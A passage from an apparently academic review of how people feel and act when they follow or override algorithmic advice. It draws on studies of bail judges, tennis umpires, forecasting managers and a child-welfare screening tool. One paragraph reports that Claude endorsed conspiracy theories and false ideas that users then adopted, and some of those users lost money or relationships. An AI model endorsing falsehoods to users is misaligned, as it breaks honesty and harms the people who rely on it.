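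If people can be wrong about the direction of an effect on their own feelings, they may also be wrong about the regret of a fictional patient or investor, which many experiments ask them to predict. But the contrast involves two changes, from comparing options to seeing only one and from predicting a feeling to having it, and either could have caused the reversal. If comparison caused it, that is another reason to show each participant a single case.

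### People who followed a chatbot

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found some evidence of real regret after following AI advice. They used automated tools to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found about 50 cases in which users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

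The second comment is a counterfactual thought about a real decision, in which the user imagines having followed their own intuition. The pattern is the same as in the lottery studies, although nobody had asked these users about regret.

The cases can't show how common such regret is, because the method could detect it only if users mentioned it in the same conversation. It also would not have counted users who ignored Claude's draft, sent their own message and regretted that. And people know best what they want to say to a former partner, so they have a stronger claim to have known better than Claude than a doctor has to have known better than an algorithm about a brain scan.

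In another group of about 50 cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories and other false ideas that Claude had endorsed. Some lost money or damaged their relationships, but most expressed no regret, because they still believed the ideas.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Stachowicz and Idzikowska did put participants in Overton's position, at least in their imagination. In their stories about tickets, a jacket and shares, rejecting the advice brought no more regret overall than following it. Splitting the results by the source of the advice gives these averages on the five-point scale:

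| Source of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.10 | 3.93 |
| Human expert | 3.96 | 4.07 |

Overall, it made no difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert (*p* = 0.967). A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in regret between following and rejecting the advice runs from 0.17 points higher after following to 0.11 points higher after rejecting.

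The advice-accuracy confound should have made rejecting the advice look worse. The stories may have offset this by making both options explicit. Participants who had followed the advice to wait for a cheaper ticket knew they could have bought a ticket immediately, so they too could easily imagine having chosen differently. They also read nothing about what they had thought before getting the advice, so they had no initial judgment to regret abandoning.

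The table gives weak evidence that the source of the advice matters. Following an algorithm's advice led to slightly more regret than rejecting it, whereas following an expert's advice led to less. This would make sense if people see taking advice as the norm when it comes from an expert but not when it comes from an algorithm. It would also fit the consulting experiment in which using AI added more regret than departing from the office norm. However, the pattern was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and regret did not differ reliably between the algorithm and the expert in either column.

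A bigger problem is how the researchers measured regret. They averaged participants' agreement with two statements, one about wishing they had chosen differently and one about feeling responsible. The usual check on such a score is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to its items go together. For a score with two items, it is approximately

$$\alpha = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the items. Researchers often look for an alpha of at least 0.7. Here, alpha for the regret score and a similar disappointment score ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the story, which implies correlations of only about 0.15 to 0.34.

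Participants who wished they had chosen differently often didn't feel especially responsible. Decision justification theory treats the wish and the feeling of responsibility as separate parts of regret, and averaging them can hide opposite effects. If rejecting correct advice strengthened the wish and following wrong advice strengthened the feeling of responsibility, the average could be the same in both cases.

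The disappointment score measured how much participants wished that events outside their control had turned out differently and how much they saw those events as the cause. After an expert's advice, participants were more disappointed if they had followed it (3.71) than if they had rejected it (3.28). After an algorithm's advice, the averages were 3.47 for those who followed it and 3.54 for those who rejected it. Perhaps people can feel let down by an expert in a way they can't by software, but this score also had low reliability.

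### Managers who adjusted a forecast

The closest experiment with professionals measured responsibility rather than regret. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch recruited managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who controlled a budget and supervised at least one person. The 143 who passed the comprehension questions imagined running a business that made walking aids. They forecast the next year's sales by keeping or adjusting a recommendation from either a marketing expert or an AI, and earned slightly more if their forecast was accurate.

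Aschauer and colleagues deliberately made the recommendation poor by using a formula unsuited to sales that grow every year. Managers whose forecasts were off by more than 10% had to write a justification for the company's board. In some versions, managers who had left the recommendation unchanged were excused from writing one. The researchers call the adviser in these versions "blamable".

Managers felt less responsible for the final forecast when the adviser was blamable, whether it was a person or an AI. Those who made larger adjustments tended to feel more responsible. The average adjustment was 4.9%, and each extra point of felt responsibility on a seven-point scale went with an adjustment about 0.8 percentage points larger. The link was about equally strong for human and AI advisers.

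This may not contradict the lottery studies, in which following advice made people feel more culpable, because the managers rated their responsibility before they learned the actual sales. Like the people who compared the lottery options in advance, they may have assumed that following advice would protect them. Feeling responsible is also different from feeling culpable, because people can be proud of a decision they feel responsible for. The managers who made larger adjustments expected their forecasts to be more accurate, and they were usually right because the recommendation was poor.

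The researchers did not randomly assign the size of the adjustment, so overriding a recommendation might make managers feel responsible, or managers who already feel responsible might be more willing to override. The evidence on excusing managers is better because the researchers did assign that at random. It shows that an organization can reduce managers' sense of responsibility by excusing those who follow a recommendation, which is close to creating an injunctive norm.

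The managers did not treat the two advisers alike when it came to the forecast itself. The average adjustments were:

| Adviser | Following doesn't excuse the manager | Following excuses the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers left more of a bad forecast uncorrected when following the human expert offered them protection. Following the AI offered the same protection, but they didn't use it. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expected their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than a machine. The difference between the advisers fell just short of conventional significance (*p* = 0.059), and the two groups that could be excused had only 23 and 33 managers. Having to write 200 characters to an imaginary board is also a mild threat compared with losing a job or a patient.

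### What professionals think afterwards

No experiment seems to have measured regret or recorded counterfactual thoughts among doctors, managers or other professionals who followed or overrode an algorithm and then learned that they were wrong.

Several studies come close to testing the decision-maker's own regret. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, asked 68 German clinicians to rate an AI system's trustworthiness, explainability and responsibility in one of three cases. In one case, an emergency team and the AI disagreed under time pressure. Ratings of responsibility did not differ reliably between the cases, but the clinicians were assessing a described situation, not a past mistake of their own. The German physicians in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice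 Liability* judged a fictional colleague rather than themselves.

Doctors often seem to treat their own judgment as the starting point. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, physicians gave interviews after trying an AI system that supports clinical decisions. Many preferred to make a complete assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question it. When they couldn't follow the system's reasoning, they often went back to their own assessment. But others started from the recommendation, so the norm may vary between doctors using the same tool.

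*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) uses the same starting point in a calculation. It assigns made-up values to a clinician's decisions about possible cancers, depending on what the clinician would have decided without AI. Finding a cancer that the clinician would otherwise have missed earns 5 points. Missing one that the clinician would otherwise have found loses 30, because a later review might ask how the clinician could have missed it. Missing one that the clinician would have missed anyway loses nothing, even if the AI had flagged it. Overton would therefore lose no points, while Follett would lose 30 by deferring against the examination. These values illustrate how the choice of norm can reverse the comparison.

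When researchers ask people to explain their regret, the answers can help identify the norm. In *Would I regret being different?*, one participant who had imagined using AI thought a senior analyst might have given better guidance. Another mentioned going against "standard company procedure". Both would have scored high on a regret scale, which would not show that the first was concerned with the quality of the help and the second with a norm.

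Researchers could use old scans with known diagnoses to ask radiologists the same question after real decisions without putting patients at risk. Half the radiologists would record their own reading before seeing the AI's, and the other half would see the AI's reading from the start. After learning the correct diagnosis, they would complete the sentence "If only…" and rate their regret. If a first judgment becomes the norm, recording it should increase regret after following wrong advice and reduce regret after overriding correct advice.

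## Records and interviews from workplaces that use algorithms

Workplaces already keep records of what professionals do when an algorithm advises them. If professionals expect a failed override to hurt or to bring blame, they should reject an option less often once an algorithm recommends it, even if the recommendation tells them nothing new about the case. Researchers can test this with the records. The records don't show what anyone was thinking, but interviews can provide some of that information.

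### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013 in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a court officer telephoned a judge and described the case. The officer had scored the defendant with a dozen yes-or-no questions, such as whether another case was pending. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges could hear the level but not the score, and had a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money to be released.

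Until June 2011, the risk level came without a recommendation. A new state law then recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation about the rest. The scoring didn't change. Judges who disagreed with a recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

After the recommendations began, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31% to about 46%, while decisions about high-risk defendants hardly changed. The recommendations gave judges who already used the risk levels no new information about defendants, so judges who cared only about predictions should not have changed their decisions.

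That comparison has two weaknesses. High-risk defendants differ from the others in many ways, and the law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright dealt with the first by comparing defendants with scores just below and just above each cut-off. The table gives the gap in their chances of release without money bail, in percentage points:

| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
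|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (only moderate gets the recommendation) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate (both get the recommendation) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Even before the law, judges were more lenient with defendants just below the high-risk cut-off than with those just above it, partly because of the label and partly because defendants above it more often had felony convictions. After the law, the gap nearly doubled. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the 16% rate among defendants who scored 14.

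The lower cut-off helps with the second weakness. Defendants on both sides of it got the same recommendation, so Albright attributed the small change there to judges who had begun to use the risk levels. Dividing 7.9 by 9.9 suggests that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. In the other 20%, the law introduced the label and the recommendation together, so the label's share has to come off the estimate:

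$$R = 6.2 - 0.2L, \qquad 0 \le L \le 8.1$$

Here $R$ is the effect of the recommendation and $L$ is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", both in percentage points. The recommendation alone therefore added 4.6 to 6.2 points, which increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these marginal cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) put the increase at 50%, the figure that Ozer and colleagues quote. The newer range reflects only uncertainty about the label's effect, with the 80% taken as exact. The data from before the law span less than three months, so chance could have moved the estimate further.

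Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk without a label. The share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Why judges became more lenient

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes cheaper for judges. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the decision looks like a mistake. If the judge keeps the same person in jail, nobody can find out what would have happened. In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

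$$P(\text{misconduct}) \times c_{\text{mistake}} > P(\text{detention}) \times c_{\text{detention}}$$

The judge weighs the reputational damage they would suffer if a defendant released without money bail committed misconduct against the damage if the defendant couldn't pay bail and stayed in jail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misconduct has a 15% chance and would do 4 units of damage, while requiring money bail has a 50% chance of leading to detention, which would do 1 unit. The expected damage is 0.60 units without money bail and 0.50 with it, so the judge requires it. If the algorithm's recommendation reduces the damage from misconduct to 3 units, the first figure falls to 0.45 and the judge releases the defendant without money bail, even though the chance of misconduct is still 15%.

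Some anecdotes support this. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man whose bail had been set low killed someone. Critics objected in part that the low bail did not match the risk assessment.

The Kentucky results show that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the prediction it conveyed, but norm theory could also explain the results. Before the law, judges required money bail from about seven in ten low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who released one without it, and then heard of a new crime, could easily think "If only I had set bail." Once the state recommended release, requiring money became the exception, and that thought should have become less compelling. Both explanations predict more releases, and court records don't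 include judges' counterfactual thoughts, which would help to distinguish the two.

It is also possible that some judges thought they ought to do what the legislature asked, whatever it meant for their reputations. Others may have learned something from the recommendation after all. Risk levels rank defendants but don't show how often people at each level get into trouble, so a judge could have taken the recommendation as a hint that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they sounded.

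It also matters who made the recommendation. In Camner McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, Albright suggests that the legislature may now take some of the blame for a lenient choice. The algorithm sorted the defendants, but elected lawmakers decided what judges should do with each group, and a hospital's software has no comparable authority. Official guidance can also influence judges without a predictive algorithm. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that mistakes in calculating the recommended guideline sentence affected the sentences judges imposed.

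### Rejecting an all-clear and rejecting a warning

Kentucky's judges still rejected the recommendation about half the time. A 15-point increase from the original 31% means that about 46% of the defendants the recommendation covered went home without money bail.

But when these judges required money from low-risk defendants, they were rejecting an all-clear, whereas Dr. Overton rejected a warning that came true. If the defendant stays in jail, there is no new crime and no missed court date, so the judge never gets the bad news that prompts an "If only." Frequent overrides of this kind are therefore weak evidence of how professionals feel about ignoring warnings.

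*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before an election, judges in competitive partisan races became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The judges may well have feared that an opponent would publicise a rejected warning, even though the survey respondents hardly punished a fictional judge for rejecting one. The judges may also have wanted to look tough, regardless of the algorithm. That would be the better explanation if they also detained more of the defendants whom the algorithm rated low-risk.

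Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Albright suggests that such an arrest increases scrutiny of lenient judges, so a mistake would have worse consequences for them. The arrest could also affect judges through memory, as in Kahneman and Miller's theory, because a recent example makes it easier to picture the next release going wrong.

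### Tennis umpires and Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis has detailed records of expert decisions that a machine can publicly show to be wrong. From March 2006, players at some tournaments could challenge a call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then determined whether the ball had landed in or out. Its average error is 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the width of a tennis ball. Hawk-Eye had tracked balls for television before tournaments allowed challenges, so Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, could compare umpires' initial calls in 109 matches without review and 589 matches with it.

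Umpires began to call the closest balls in more often. Among balls that landed within 20 mm of the line on either side, the share they called in rose from 42.8% to 49.0%. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that landed up to 20 mm out, and fell by an average of about 6 points for balls that landed up to 40 mm in. Within 100 mm of the line, umpires made about 8% fewer mistakes overall, though that could be due to chance.

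The shift is less certain than these figures suggest, because the tournaments with review were mostly later ones and often different events. When Almog and colleagues used only events observed both with and without review, the contrast between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.152).

The direction of the shift makes sense because the two errors have different consequences. A mistaken "out" call stops a rally that can't be resumed, so if Hawk-Eye reverses the call, the umpire has to replay the point or award it to one of the players, who may be furious. Reversing a mistaken "in" call doesn't cause this problem.

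Almog and colleagues originally tried to estimate how much being overruled bothers umpires, using a model in which umpires balance the mental effort of watching closely against the unpleasantness of each kind of error. The estimate in the first version of the paper was that umpires cared twice as much about wrongly calling a ball out once review began. A February 2025 version reduced this to 37% more. The main text of the latest version gives no estimate, and the researchers acknowledge there that the data can't separate embarrassment from other explanations, such as umpires learning from their mistakes or relying on Hawk-Eye to correct them. A leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

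Within matches, umpires became more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call. The shift was 11.5 points larger than after a challenge that upheld an "out" call, so being wrong seemed to matter more than being reviewed. Umpires might behave this way because they think "If only I had let them play on", or because the reversal is good evidence that they have been calling too many balls out.

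Stopping play is also an action, and people often expect to regret actions more than inaction, which would give umpires another reason to let play continue when they are unsure about a ball.

Umpires call the ball before they know what Hawk-Eye will find, so they are neither following nor overriding its advice. Overton would be in the same position if he or she discharged the patient and saw the algorithm's warning an hour later. That might be humiliating, and fear of it might make Overton more cautious with the next patient, but there would have been no recommendation to override. The tennis records are evidence that experts change their behaviour when a machine can publicly prove them wrong, but being publicly proved wrong is only part of what makes a failed override unpleasant.

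### A child-abuse hotline

Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped them by scoring reports from 1 to 20, though they sometimes reject its warnings. The current version estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from the home within two years.

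The county's software selects the expected decision by default in some cases. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), it selects "investigate" if the score is at least 18 and a child under 16 lives in the home, and "don't investigate" if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. In both cases, staff see the name of the protocol instead of the score, and supervisors can change the selection.

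*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how supervisors override an algorithmic screening tool. A call screener talks to the person making the report, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends a decision to a supervisor, who makes the final choice. If the tool's score is 18 or more, the supervisor has to complete a separate override process to close the report.

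These rules create an injunctive norm and make it slightly laborious to break that norm, but they haven't made overriding rare. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined the hotline's records from the tool's first 17 months. Staff investigated only 66% of the reports that the tool labelled "mandatory" investigations. They closed the rest, about a third, although this needed a supervisor's approval. The county cites an earlier study that found about a quarter were closed, and says that supervisors still override the defaults regularly.

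The tool did influence staff. Before its launch, they had investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Limited capacity may be one reason the increase wasn't larger. Staff investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after the launch, probably because the agency was already handling as many as it could, so investigating every flagged family may have meant not investigating others.

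These records are more informative because, for some time, a technical fault made the tool use incorrect data for some scores. Staff therefore sometimes saw a mandatory label on a report that didn't qualify for one, or no label on a report that did. They investigated 57% of the reports labelled by mistake, compared with 66% of all labelled reports. Among the reports that should have had the label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw.

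Staff seem to have relied on their own reading of each case. If the label had set the standard for a normal decision, they would probably have investigated fewer of the reports that had wrongly lost it. They still had access to the correct records and the details of the call, which probably explains how they recognised serious cases without the label. The fault didn't affect reports at random, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment's, but it came from trained staff making decisions about real children.

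### How hotline staff explain their overrides

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the same hotline. Staff said they decided whether to override based mainly on the details of the allegations. In one case, the score seemed high because the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated or quarrelling parents had repeatedly reported each other, and every new report could push the score up. Staff also investigated a family with a low score because a relative who was missing from the tool's data was visiting the child.

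Call screeners had received little training in how the tool worked, and the county kept the details from them so that they couldn't manipulate the score. They made a game of guessing it and, after reading a family's history, would "gamble on what this score's gonna be". One supervisor described colleagues puzzling over a score of 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it.

In Kahneman and Miller's terms, the score is the surprising event here. Staff form their own impression of the family, then judge the score normal or strange against it. This is close to what the own-judgment account predicts, and it suggests that a hotline worker who followed a strange-looking score and turned out to be wrong might think, "If only I had trusted what I heard on the phone." However, the researchers asked about current practice rather than past mistakes, so nobody described such a regret.

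According to the county's summary of these interviews, some screeners felt pressured to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of opposing it. Kawakami and colleagues add that organizational pressure can affect how much staff rely on the tool, whether or not they trust it. Such pressure makes overriding harder before anyone knows the outcome. A tired screener might accept a default to avoid the paperwork, without imagining a child coming to harm.

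The approval rule could even make a failed override easier to accept. A screener whose supervisor has agreed to close a report can share the responsibility and has a record that the supervisor found the reasons convincing. If Overton's hospital required a second doctor to approve every override, Overton might override less often but feel better about the overrides that went ahead.

### Fear of overriding, and overriding anyway

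Some clinicians do fear going against an algorithm. Albright quotes a school therapist's reaction to the idea of overruling a program that rates a student as high risk: "you're just going to let them go?" The therapist is imagining an accusation before anything has gone wrong. This is the closest any of these sources comes to a counterfactual thought about an override, but it is a single remark, and a teacher's warning might just as easily have prompted it.

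Fear of overriding an algorithm also doesn't guarantee that professionals will follow it, since they can still treat their own judgment as the starting point. In the survey of remote radiologists described earlier, a third felt legally vulnerable when they overrode their AI, but hardly any trusted it when it contradicted their first impression.

Judges also override recommendations routinely. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia that relied on risk assessments had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's results, since a defendant who can afford money bail is released either way. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that judges are inconsistent across types of defendants, and criticises researchers for assuming without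 evidence that people follow these tools uncritically. With so much variation, "what judges normally do" may be too vague to serve as a norm, since one judge could override daily and another only rarely.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than random choice. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Judges might learn to make fewer failed overrides if the failures were reliably painful, but they may not get the chance. A judge who wrongly detains someone never sees the mistake, and one who wrongly releases someone may hear about it only if the new crime is serious.

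Professionals may nonetheless find it harder to overturn an algorithm's output than a colleague's. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with the same deliberately inaccurate mark, attributed to either a person or an AI. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, the experts were more likely to accept a mark that was too harsh if they thought it came from an AI. Only the label varied, so it must have caused the difference. But the experts may have accepted the mark because they assumed that software applies standards consistently, not because they expected to regret changing it.
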